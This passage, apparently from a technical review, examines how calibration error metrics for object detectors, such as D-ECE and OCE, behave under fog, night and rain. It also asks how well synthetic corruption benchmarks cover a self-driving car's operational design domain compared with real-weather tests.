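Suppose that fog covers the 100 objects in the clear-weather example, where the detector returned 100 boxes and 70 were correct. It now returns 30 boxes with a score of 0.9, of which 27 are correct, and 20 boxes with a score of 0.5, of which 8 are correct. Precision is still 0.9 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so

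$$\text{D-ECE} = \frac{30}{50}\,|0.9-0.9| + \frac{20}{50}\,|0.4-0.5| = 0.04$$

D-ECE is the same as in clear weather, but the detector now finds 35 objects instead of 70, so recall has fallen from 70% to 35%. D-ECE depends on each bin's share of the boxes, not on the total, so it can't change if fog removes half of the correct boxes and half of the false boxes from every bin.

Calibration error is a poor guide for choosing an operating threshold. Park and colleagues varied the threshold for four transformer detectors and found that D-ECE and LaECE0 were lowest near a threshold of 1, where a detector discards almost all of its predictions.

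They propose an object-level calibration error (OCE), which averages over real objects instead of boxes. With a single class and one IoU cut-off, it is

$$\text{OCE} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-\bar{p}_j)^2$$

Here J is the number of real objects, and p̄_j is the average score of the boxes that sufficiently overlap object j. A missed object has p̄_j = 0 and adds the maximum error of 1. If the false boxes in the example overlap no real object, OCE is 0.35 in clear weather and 0.67 in fog.

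OCE also misses some errors, such as a confident false box on an empty road. It combines calibration with recall, so a rise in OCE doesn't show which of the two got worse. It works best as a complement to D-ECE.

When a detector misses objects, the mix of remaining boxes can also change. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) measured calibration error by object size, averaged over ten IoU cut-offs. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the error was 47.7 for small objects and 30.8 for large ones. If fog hid only the small objects, the overall error could fall without any improvement for either size. On COCO, the error was 35.7 for small objects and 40.8 for large ones, so losing small objects could raise the overall error.

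### Faint boxes dilute the error

Now suppose the evaluator also includes 900 boxes with a score of 0.02, of which 18 are correct. These boxes make up most of the total, and their calibration error is zero because their precision, 18/900 = 0.02, equals their score.

| | Clear | Fog | Fog, with faint boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 100 | 50 | 950 |
| Correct boxes | 70 | 35 | 53 |
| Recall | 70% | 35% | 53% |
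| D-ECE | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| OCE | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

D-ECE falls to about 0.002, a twentieth of its previous value, although the scores of the original 50 boxes are as inaccurate as before. A car with an ordinary operating threshold would discard all 900 faint boxes, so it would not benefit from the extra recall.

This can happen even if the faint boxes aren't perfectly calibrated. If all 900 were false, D-ECE would be 0.021, about half its original value.

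Dilution also occurs with real detectors. Popordanoska and colleagues measured a calibration error of 28.5 for Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes when they kept boxes scoring above 0.5, and 22.6 when they kept those above 0.1. Huseljic and colleagues found that DETR looked worse calibrated than Faster R-CNN on a reliability diagram but had a lower calibration error. Most of DETR's predictions had scores near 0 or 1, so the large gaps in the middle of its diagram added little to the error.

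### Did dilution produce the low YOLO figures?

The YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested had calibration errors between 0.012 and 0.019 in fog and about 0.014 at night. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that YOLOv8n returned about 2,000 boxes on the 487 night images. About 62% of those boxes were correct, compared with 80% in clear weather.

Suppose these 2,000 boxes were overconfident by 0.1 at night. Adding about 12,400 well-calibrated faint boxes would hide this serious error by diluting the overall figure to 0.014. A detector could easily add that many, since it amounts to only 26 per image. Taylor and colleagues' YOLOv8x produced 43 to 117 false boxes per night image when they lowered its threshold enough to limit misses.

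The confidence scores may also have fallen along with precision. If the calibration error covers only the 2,000 boxes, their average confidence must have dropped from at least 0.78 in clear weather to at most 0.64 at night, which accounts for most of the drop in precision.

The published results don't show which explanation is right, because they leave out the minimum confidence score and the number of boxes. Recalculating the calibration error above a stated confidence threshold would settle the question.

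The comparison with DETR is also uncertain. A standard DETR makes 100 predictions per image, or 48,700 on the night images, but the precision and recall imply only about 7,700 boxes. Most of the 48,700 predictions would have scores near zero, so the calibration error could not have reached 0.58 if all of them had been included. DETR's error must therefore come from a filtered set. If the YOLO errors come from unfiltered predictions, the filtering could explain much of the difference between the detectors.

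### Can different averaging prevent dilution?

One remedy is to give every bin equal weight. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* calls this the average calibration error and notes that it stops faint boxes from dominating. In the foggy example with faint boxes, the three bins have gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0, so the average is 0.033 however many faint boxes there are. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) also considers the ordinary weighted error less informative for safety-critical work because it gives more weight to bins with many boxes. The drawback of equal weighting is that a bin with three boxes counts as much as one with 900.

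Adaptive calibration error, also abbreviated ACE, doesn't solve this problem. It sets the bin edges so that each bin contains about the same number of boxes (*Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, 2023). If the 950 boxes in the example go into ten bins of 95, nine bins contain only faint boxes, and the error is still 0.002.

Another option is to average within each image before averaging over images, so that an image with many boxes doesn't dominate. *Correctness Metric Matters* compares the two methods on infrared drone images. In the group with the lowest contrast between people and background, many faint false boxes made the per-box average error 0.0017 lower than the per-image average. In the other two groups, the per-box average was 0.0070 and 0.0061 higher. Averaging over boxes therefore made the low-contrast images look slightly better compared with the others.

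### When scores keep up with precision

A flat calibration error is good news if the scores fall by as much as precision does. If fog lowers the precision of a group of boxes from 0.9 to 0.7 and their average score also falls to 0.7, the group is still calibrated, and a car using the detector can respond to the lower scores. If the average score falls only to 0.85, the detector is overconfident by 0.15 on those boxes.

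In heavy rain, the confidence of Diet and colleagues' classifier fell almost as much as its accuracy, which is close to ideal. Park and colleagues found that confidence correlated with AP in fog, but this doesn't establish calibration, because scores that are all 0.2 too high would correlate just as well.

Even clear training images contain small, distant and half-hidden objects, which probably teach a detector to give lower scores when the evidence is weak. A car fading into fog resembles a distant car in clear weather, so its score should fall. Scores are more likely to stay high as accuracy falls when the new conditions create a convincing false object, such as a reflection on a wet road.

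The background can change a detector's confidence even if the object stays the same. *Correctness Metric Matters* tested this by cutting people out of low-contrast infrared images and pasting them into high-contrast ones. Confidence rose by 0.15 more than when the people were pasted into other low-contrast images. Moving people from high-contrast to low-contrast images lowered confidence by 0.11. These tests used only 44 and 36 cases, but they suggest that confidence depends on the whole scene, which may or may not change in line with precision.

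### Why DETR's scores lag

DETR's training gives it a specific reason to be overconfident. Most of its predictions don't correspond to any object, so the training loss typically gives errors on these background predictions a weight of only w = 0.1. Park and colleagues derived the score that minimises this loss for a prediction with probability P of matching a real object:

$$s^*(P) = \frac{P}{P + w(1-P)}$$

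With w = 1, the best score would equal P. With w = 0.1, it is much higher.

| Probability of a match | Best score for the loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

If bad weather lowers the probability of a match from 0.9 to 0.5, the score falls by only 0.08, so even a detector that correctly recognised the added difficulty would become far more overconfident.

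The estimates for Mahin and colleagues' DETR fit this pattern. For the detector's overall precision of 0.40 in clear weather and 0.19 at night, the formula gives scores of 0.87 and 0.70, close to the estimated average confidences of 0.83 and 0.77. This is only rough support, because precision isn't exactly the probability of a match and the formula isn't meant for averages. Huseljic and colleagues provide more direct support, since they improved a detector's calibration by retraining its last layers with a different weight for the background class.

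### The starting point matters

As the CorCOCO results suggested, the same shift can raise or lower calibration error, depending on whether a detector starts out overconfident or underconfident. It can also leave the error unchanged. Suppose a shift raises every detector's scores by 0.06 relative to precision, and each detector's boxes are all in one bin.

| Signed gap before the shift | Signed gap after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
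|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 (overconfident) | +0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| −0.03 (underconfident) | +0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| −0.06 (underconfident) | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The error triples for the first detector, stays flat for the second and disappears for the third. In a study that reports only the unsigned error, the third detector would appear the most reliable under shift, although the shift affected all three equally.

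Training also affects how well calibrated a detector is before any shift. The ranking of Deformable DETR and Cal-DETR on Cityscapes changed when Kuzucu and colleagues trained them for longer and on larger images than earlier papers had.

| Training on Cityscapes | D-ECE, earlier settings | D-ECE, longer training | AP, earlier settings | AP, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Deformable DETR | 13.8 | 2.9 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
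| Cal-DETR | 8.4 | 4.0 | 28.4 | 34.9 |

With the earlier settings, Cal-DETR appeared to improve calibration by 5.4 points. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained for longer and changed the image size, ordinary Deformable DETR was slightly better on both measures. They made both changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

A poorly trained detector can also make a shift look milder than it is, because its calibration error is already high before the shift. A rise from 13.8 to 16.8 is a 22% increase, while the same three-point rise from 2.9 would roughly double the error.

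### A fixed threshold of 0.3 changes the rankings

The usual D-ECE threshold of 0.3 limits dilution, but it suits some detectors better than others. Park and colleagues found that OCE was lowest at a threshold of about 0.3 for Cal-DETR and 0.5 for UP-DETR. A threshold of 0.3 therefore keeps more of the predictions that UP-DETR was trained to suppress.

The ranking of calibration methods can depend on the threshold. When Kuzucu and colleagues compared methods for Deformable DETR on COCO, Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3, but temperature scaling did much better at the other thresholds they tested.

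A fixed score threshold can also hide the effect of a shift. In the clear-weather example, 40 boxes have a score of 0.5 and a precision of 0.4. If fog lowers their scores to 0.28 and doesn't change the other 60 boxes, a threshold of 0.3 excludes the 40 miscalibrated boxes from the evaluation. D-ECE then falls from 0.04 to zero, even though recall drops from 70% to 54%.

### Small test sets inflate the error

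Even a perfectly calibrated detector will show some calibration error by chance. If 20 boxes each have a 50% chance of being correct, their measured precision will differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average. D-ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

For a perfectly calibrated detector with n_m boxes and a true precision of p_m in bin m, the expected error is roughly

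$$\text{E}[\text{D-ECE}] \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\sqrt{\frac{2\,p_m(1-p_m)}{\pi\,n_m}}$$

The table gives this error for boxes spread evenly over all scores.

| Boxes | 10 bins | 25 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

The error is smaller when scores cluster near 0 and 1, because outcomes there are more predictable. In a simulation where the true error was known, Popordanoska and colleagues found that D-ECE with 20 bins needed a few thousand boxes to estimate it well.

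Kuzucu and colleagues' Cityscapes test is small by this standard. It has 250 images, and LaECE0 uses 25 bins for each of eight classes, or 200 bins. A rare class with 50 boxes would average two per bin but count as much as the car class. Versions of D-ECE that sort boxes by position and size as well as confidence need even more data, because five bins for each of the five quantities make 3,125 bins.

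Shifts usually reduce the number of boxes, which raises this chance error. Halving the boxes in every bin raises the error by about 40%. Small samples therefore tend to make calibration look worse under shift, so they can't explain why Kuzucu and colleagues' LaECE0 fell in fog. LaACE0, which doesn't average within bins and so avoids this bias, fell too.

Chance error is another reason to suspect dilution in the YOLO results. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would have an average D-ECE of about 0.02 on 2,000 boxes spread evenly over the seven bins from 0.3 to 1. All three YOLO detectors had a lower error at night, about 0.014. Luck, fewer bins or clustered scores could explain this, but including thousands of low-confidence boxes would easily explain it.

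D-ECE also varies between training runs. In Popordanoska and colleagues' three runs of FCOS on Cityscapes, it was 13.2 ± 1.2, so a one-point change in a single run is weak evidence of a change in calibration.

### Which comparisons remain valid?

| Comparison | How far it can be trusted |
|---|---|
| One detector on clear and shifted images, in one paper | Valid for the boxes it returns, if the threshold and bins stay the same |
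| Two detectors or methods in one paper | Valid at the threshold used, if both are well trained |
| Direction of change in two papers | Useful if both use the same measure and threshold |
| Exact values in two papers | Valid only if the threshold, IoU cut-off, bins, classes and training also match |
| D-ECE in one paper and LaECE0 in another | Not valid |

By these rules, Munir and colleagues can be right that Deformable DETR's D-ECE rises in fog, and Kuzucu and colleagues can also be right that its LaECE0 falls. Mahin and colleagues' results support the claim that calibration error rises for their Faster R-CNN and DETR on the bad-weather images, but they aren't enough to firmly rank YOLO above DETR.

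### What should a calibration report contain?

A report should state the score threshold and the number of boxes above it for every test condition. Readers can then check for dilution and estimate the chance error. It should also say how the software removed duplicate boxes, because that step can reverse the direction of the error. Huseljic and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's object scores were overconfident after the usual filtering and underconfident before it.

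Recall at the same threshold shows how many objects the calibration error leaves out. In the foggy example, the number of boxes falls from 100 to 50 and recall falls from 70% to 35%, while D-ECE stays at 0.04.

The report should give the signed gap in each bin, or at least the average confidence and precision, to show whether the scores are too high or too low. It should also give these results by class, because opposite errors for cars and pedestrians can cancel within a bin.

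Some classes will have too few boxes for a reliable calibration error. Mahin and colleagues' precision and recall imply that YOLOv8n returned only about 17 bus boxes at night, five of them correct. For such a class, the numbers of boxes and missed objects are more informative than the calibration error.

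## What do synthetic shifts leave out of a real operational design domain?

Even a complete calibration report covers only the images in its test set. Whether its results apply to a particular car depends on how closely those images match the car's driving conditions. Engineers have a standard way of describing these conditions, the operational design domain (ODD), which they can use to check which conditions the synthetic test sets include.

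### What an ODD contains

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system, including any limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic or type of road. This is the usual definition, from the engineering society SAE International's standard J3016, and the British Standards Institution reproduces it in its glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). ASAM, a car-industry standards association, gives the example of a system that drives only on four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

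This definition leaves open which conditions to list. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, drew up a British list known as PAS 1883. ISO (2023), the international standards organisation, used the same three groups in its standard ISO 34503:

- Scenery is everything fixed, such as road types, lanes, signs, road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures.
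- Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself.

The current British edition, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503.

An ODD can make one condition depend on another. Khastgir's example is a system that may drive at up to 70 mph without rain but only up to 40 mph in rain.

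ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in the area where the car will operate. A car whose ODD excludes snow may still encounter snow there, and it then needs a safe fallback, such as stopping. ISO adds that no practical ODD can list everything that may happen on the road.

### What the synthetic sets cover

The table compares the main ODD attributes with the 15 standard corruptions and Foggy Cityscapes. "Absent" means the software never changes the attribute, although the original photographs may contain some variety. The table omits connectivity because it doesn't affect camera images.

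| ODD attribute | The 15 corruptions | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Mist and fog | Partly covered: similar haze at all distances | Covered for daytime: haze thickens with distance |
| Snowfall | Partly covered: flakes in the air, none on the ground | Absent |
| Low temperature | Partly covered: frost over the picture | Absent |
| Light | Partly covered: brighter pictures and lower contrast, but no night | Absent |
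| The car's own motion | Partly covered: motion blur and zoom blur | Absent |
| Rainfall | Absent | Absent |
| Wind | Absent | Absent |
| Sand, dust, smoke, volcanic ash | Absent | Absent |
| Wet, icy or snow-covered roads | Absent | Absent |
| Road types, junctions, roadworks | Absent | Absent |
| Other road users | Absent | Absent |

The row on sand, dust, smoke and ash follows FAME's *Particulates* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving. The entry also lists marine particles near coasts.

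Most of the corruptions mainly represent faults in the camera or the image file rather than conditions in the environment. These are the three kinds of noise, the four kinds of blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and the elastic transform. Together, these ten account for two thirds of the weight in mPC, the average accuracy under corruption. Some are related to driving conditions, since darkness makes images grainy and speed blurs them, but a detector's mPC can improve a great deal without the detector getting any better in bad weather.

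The scales don't match either. Khastgir's list uses physical units, including millimetres per hour and lux (a measure of light). "Snow, severity 3" has no physical unit, so an engineer can't tell whether it lies inside a car's ODD. Foggy Cityscapes is better in this respect because its three fog levels correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m.

### The scene stays the same

Foggy Cityscapes and Cityscapes-C alter the original Cityscapes images but leave the scenes in them unchanged. When software adds snow to a summer street, the pedestrians still wear T-shirts and the cyclists are still out. In real snow, people wear hoods and thick coats, snow covers parked cars, and cyclists are rarer. FAME's *Weather* (2025) also mentions lanes blocked by snow or wind-blown debris.

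Changes that accompany real snow, such as heavier clothing, can affect calibration even if the falling snow does not. A detector may give well-calibrated scores to people in T-shirts seen through synthetic snow but scores that are too low to people in hoods and long coats, an error the synthetic test would miss.

### Fog, rain and the camera

The formula behind Foggy Cityscapes uses one fog density and one background glow for the whole image, so it leaves out fog banks and headlight glare. In real fog, droplets scatter headlight beams into bright halos that can hide a pedestrian beside an oncoming car. At the middle fog level, the formula leaves 61% of the contrast at 50 m, whether or not a headlight is next to the pedestrian.

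Rain is missing from the 15 corruptions. The closest effect is spatter, which is reserved for tuning. A raindrop on the lens or windscreen bends light, replacing part of the image with a blurred, displaced piece of the scene. Michaelis and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Alexander von Bernuth and colleagues simulated drops on the windscreen in KITTI images and a detector's performance fell. Wet roads also add reflections, which synthetic rain streaks on an image of a dry road don't reproduce. A detector that draws a confident box around a car's reflection becomes more overconfident.

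Benchmarks also add corruption to finished pictures. In a real camera, noise arises at the sensor, and the camera then fills in colours, smooths the noise, sharpens edges, adjusts the brightness and usually compresses the file. Suppose the smoothing step replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block centred on it. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 9 brightness levels falls to 3, and neighbouring pixels now share much of their noise, so it appears as soft blotches instead of sharp specks. Adding specks after this step produces pictures the camera would rarely take, so the collapse of detectors under Gaussian noise may poorly predict how they behave at night.

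### Combinations, sequences and frequencies

Each corrupted picture contains one effect, while a November evening can combine darkness, rain, spray and glare. In the BDD100K tests with synthetic rain, an ordinary detector was much less accurate in rain at night than on clear nights or in rain at dusk. Testing every combination isn't practical, because the 15 corruptions form 105 pairs. With five severities for each corruption, the pairs alone would require 2,625 versions of every picture, compared with 75 for single corruptions. Many of the pairs also aren't worth testing. An ODD helps narrow the choice because it shows which combinations a car can meet.

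Synthetic corruptions don't persist over time, because the test images are separate photographs. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames and each frame is independent, it misses the pedestrian in five frames in a row only 0.2% of the time. If the misses instead come from a drop of water that covers the pedestrian throughout, all five frames fail together, and the figure can approach 30%. Tracking software can bridge one missed frame but not a long run of them. ODD standards are starting to cover changes over time. The scope of the new British guide, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time.

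The benchmark also leaves out how often each condition occurs. It gives each corruption and each severity the same weight, but a car in a mild, wet climate may drive through rain every week and through snow once a year. A single average can't represent both that car and one in northern Norway.

### Labels for objects that nobody can see

Synthetic fog datasets keep the labels of the clear pictures, including those for objects the fog hides. This lowers recall, but it can also make calibration look better than it would on real foggy photographs. Suppose a detector draws 20 boxes around faint shapes in the fog, each with a score of 0.6, and 12 are on real cars. With the labels from the clear picture, precision is 0.6 and the calibration error is zero. An annotator with only the foggy picture might overlook 6 of the 12 cars. Precision would then be 0.3, and the same boxes would look overconfident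 by 0.3.

The labels from the clear picture are more accurate here. A dataset of real fog needs a second view of the scene, such as a photograph from a clear day or a lidar scan, for its labels to be as accurate.

### Do synthetic tests predict natural ones?

Michaelis and colleagues argued that nobody can foresee every condition a car will meet, so testing a detector on a wide range of distortions it hasn't seen in training is more useful than trying to reproduce a list of driving conditions. They reasoned that a detector that copes with those distortions should also cope with weather.

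To check this, they compared three versions of Faster R-CNN: one trained on ordinary images, one trained only on images repainted in the styles of paintings, and one trained on both. The table gives each version's average precision (AP).

| Test images | Clear or day, ordinary | Shifted, ordinary | Share kept | Shifted, repainted only | Shifted, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, rainy | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% | 21.0 | 28.0 |
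| BDD100K, snowy | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| Synthetic fog, 600 m visibility | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83% | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Synthetic fog, 300 m | 36.4 | 25.1 | 69% | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Synthetic fog, 150 m | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% | 22.5 | 26.2 |

Training on both kinds of image raised mPC on Cityscapes-C from 12.2 to 17.2 and also raised AP in every row of the table. The two versions were almost equally accurate on clear images, so the gains don't simply come from a better detector. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that results on the synthetic benchmark predict results under natural distortions.

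However, the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The largest gain, 7.5 points, was in synthetic dense fog. On real photographs, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.0 points.

The version trained only on repainted images beats the ordinary detector on Cityscapes-C, with an mPC of 14.7 against 12.2, and in the densest synthetic fog, but it loses by about five to seven points on real photographs of rain, snow and night. The synthetic and real results come from separate models, one set trained on Cityscapes and the other on BDD100K, but repainting lowered accuracy on clear images by a similar amount in both sets. An engineer who chose the training method by its Cityscapes-C score could have ended up with a worse detector on the road.

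### The case against transfer

In a much larger study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

Their main methodological point is that a comparison has to account for accuracy on ordinary images. A better model usually does better everywhere, which can make two tests appear to agree. They therefore fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ordinary ones, and defined the effective robustness of a model f as what is left over:

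$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\bigr)$$

If models with an accuracy of 0.80 on unshifted data typically reach 0.70 on a shifted set and one of them reaches 0.75, its effective robustness is 0.05. On most of the natural shifts, nearly all models had an effective robustness close to zero, including many designed to withstand noise or blur. The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied data, though such training didn't always help.

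A model can have high effective robustness and still perform worse than an ordinary one under shift. Some models that resist adversarial changes to pixels scored an average of 6.7 points above the curve on video frames. But among models of one common design, such robustness methods lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Similarly, the repainted-only detector loses a smaller share of its AP in real snow than the ordinary detector does, but its AP is still lower.

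Taori and colleagues tested natural shifts using newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object, neighbouring video frames, and pictures that a particular network had misclassified. None of these shifts was bad weather, so their results don't directly contradict those of Michaelis and colleagues. A network that tolerates synthetic snow might do better in real snow, but there is no obvious reason it would do better on a chair photographed from an unusual angle. Taori and colleagues' results do show that synthetic corruptions are a poor substitute for tests on another dataset or in another city.

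### Tests on real weather from 2025

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) addressed the question more directly for driving in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They compared the accuracy of segmentation networks, which label every pixel, on Cityscapes-C at severity 3 with their accuracy on ACDC's photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes. A correlation of 1 means the two tests agree perfectly, apart from differences in scale.

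| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC, all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* presents the same analysis in nearly the same words, so it doesn't independently support that conclusion. It goes further by treating the correlations as a reason to use synthetic corruptions instead of photographing bad weather.

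That advice doesn't follow for fog. A correlation of 0.349 means synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. Frost did better, although it consists of pieces of frost photographs laid over the picture. This suggests that the benchmark measures general tolerance of damaged pictures more than the effect of any particular weather. The low figure for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

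The correlations also use raw accuracy, without the correction that Taori and colleagues recommend. If some networks are better than others overall, that accounts for part of the 0.759. A correlation also describes only how the networks compare with each other. If three networks scored 60, 65 and 70 in synthetic fog but 40, 41 and 42 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, yet the synthetic scores would greatly overstate how well the networks work in real fog.

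### Does calibration transfer?

These studies measured accuracy, and there is much less evidence on whether low calibration error on synthetic images predicts low calibration error on real images.

Diet and colleagues tested their most robust classifier as a single network, with dropout, and as an ensemble. The ensemble was the best calibrated in both real bad weather and simulated heavy rain and fog, but the order of the other two changed between real and simulated weather. Three versions of one network are too few to establish a pattern.

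Gustafsson and colleagues tested calibration under real shifts, including one to satellite photographs of African countries that were missing from the training data. They didn't study detectors or compare each real shift with a synthetic version of it.

Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) found that Cal-DETR training and isotonic regression each lowered Deformable DETR's calibration error (LaECE0) on synthetically corrupted COCO images but raised it on real photographs from Objects365. A test on synthetic corruptions alone would therefore have favoured both methods. Moving from COCO to Objects365 tests a change of dataset rather than weather, so the comparison can't show whether calibration in synthetic fog predicts calibration in real fog.

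### Why dense synthetic fog and real fog disagree

In the densest synthetic fog, Michaelis and colleagues' detector lost 49% of its AP. In ACDC's real fog, the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost between 0% and 3% of their AP50. The two tests differ in almost every respect, so these results don't show that synthetic fog greatly exaggerates the danger.

| | Dense synthetic fog | ACDC fog |
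|---|---|---|
| Training images | Clear Cityscapes | Clear daytime BDD100K |
| Clear test images for comparison | The same streets without fog | Other streets in another country |
| Thickness of the fog | About 150 m visibility | Not given as a visibility |
| Source of the labels | The clear version of each picture | The foggy photographs, with clear ones of the same places to help in unclear regions |
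| Accuracy measure | AP, which rewards tight boxes | AP50 |
| Loss | 49% | 0–3% |

The comparison images probably matter most. Mahin and colleagues' clear test images contain about 13 labelled objects each, while the ACDC fog images contain about 6. Crowded scenes tend to have more small and half-hidden objects, so the ACDC scenes may have been easier than the clear ones apart from the fog. If so, this could have hidden considerable harm from the fog.

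In the lightest synthetic fog, with a visibility of about 600 m, Michaelis and colleagues' detector lost only 17% of its AP. If most of ACDC's fog is no thicker than that, thickness would also explain much of the apparent conflict.

Results on real photographs can differ just as sharply. Michaelis and colleagues' detector lost 1% of its AP on "rainy" BDD100K images, many of which show only a wet road, while Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost 19% to 35% of their AP50 on ACDC's rain images. A weather label therefore can't replace a measurement of the weather, and an engineer would need the rainfall in millimetres per hour to know which result applies to a given ODD.

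### Why researchers still use synthetic sets

Synthetic sets have a statistical advantage because each altered picture has a clean twin. Some scenes are hard in any weather, and comparing each picture with its twin removes most of that variation. Suppose accuracy scores for individual pictures have the same variance in both sets, and twins' scores have correlation r. A researcher using unrelated pictures then needs 1/(1 − r) times as many of each kind to estimate the effect of fog equally precisely. With r = 0.8, 500 pairs give the same precision as 2,500 clear and 2,500 foggy pictures. Real photographs can have some of the same advantage if someone returns to the same place in clear weather, as ACDC's makers did, but the traffic will have changed.

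Control over severity is just as useful. A researcher can thicken synthetic fog in steps and find the visibility at which a detector's confidence scores begin to exceed its precision. Researchers can't adjust real fog this way, and a real dataset may have no images at that visibility.

The third reason is cost, since the 37,500 test pictures in Cityscapes-C reuse the labels of the original 500. Software can also imitate conditions that are too rare or dangerous to photograph in quantity, such as a sandstorm on a busy road.

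A synthetic set can show that fog alone, with everything else fixed, makes a detector overconfident. But estimating how often a car's detector will be overconfident in an average winter requires that winter's scenes and how often they occur, and a synthetic set contains neither.

### What a test tied to an ODD would sample

ISO 34503 requires comparing the test scenarios with the ODD to check coverage, and ISO also considers it important to test outside the ODD. Under the standard, a scenario also includes events and the behaviour of other road users, so a test plan needs more than a list of weather types. ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a common format for exchanging ODD descriptions, which could make part of the coverage check automatic.

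A city shuttle's ODD might include day and night, rain, and fog with a visibility of at least 200 m, but not snow. A test for its detector would sample combinations of these conditions, including rain at night, across the junctions and road types on its routes. It would use the shuttle's camera with its normal processing and record whole drives, so that drops and reflections persist from frame to frame. Instruments would measure the rain, light and visibility. A second sensor or a clear-day visit would help annotators label objects that aren't visible in the camera image.

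The test would also cover conditions just outside the ODD. Foggy Cityscapes has two fog levels within this shuttle's visibility limit, at about 600 and 300 m, and a third outside it, at about 150 m. If the detector's confidence is as high at 150 m as at 300 m but its precision is lower, the shuttle can't rely on its confidence scores to detect that it has left its ODD.

The results then need weights. If condition k makes up a share w_k of the driving and has a result M_k, the average over the ODD is

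$$\bar{M} = \sum_k w_k M_k$$

The figures in this example are invented, and it assumes that the shuttle meets the same number of objects per hour in every condition.

| Condition | Share of driving | D-ECE | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.03 | 20% |
| Clear night | 20% | 0.06 | 35% |
| Rain by day | 8% | 0.08 | 30% |
| Rain at night | 2% | 0.20 | 55% |
| Average with equal weights | – | 0.09 | 35% |
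| Average weighted by driving | – | 0.04 | 24.5% |

Equal weights, as in mPC, make the shuttle look worse than it is in typical use. Weighting by driving time describes typical use but almost hides rain at night, when the shuttle misses more than half of the objects. The report therefore has to keep a separate row for each condition, with its own limit. A designer could also give extra weight to conditions where a miss does more harm, such as darkness on a road with many pedestrians.

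Patel and Jung calculate that confirming a 1% limit on wrong boxes takes at least 368 independent drives per condition. Sampling every condition in an ODD with 20 combinations of weather, light and road type would therefore take at least 7,360 drives. A developer with fewer drives could use them for the combinations that are common or especially dangerous, and use synthetic images to choose which severities to record.
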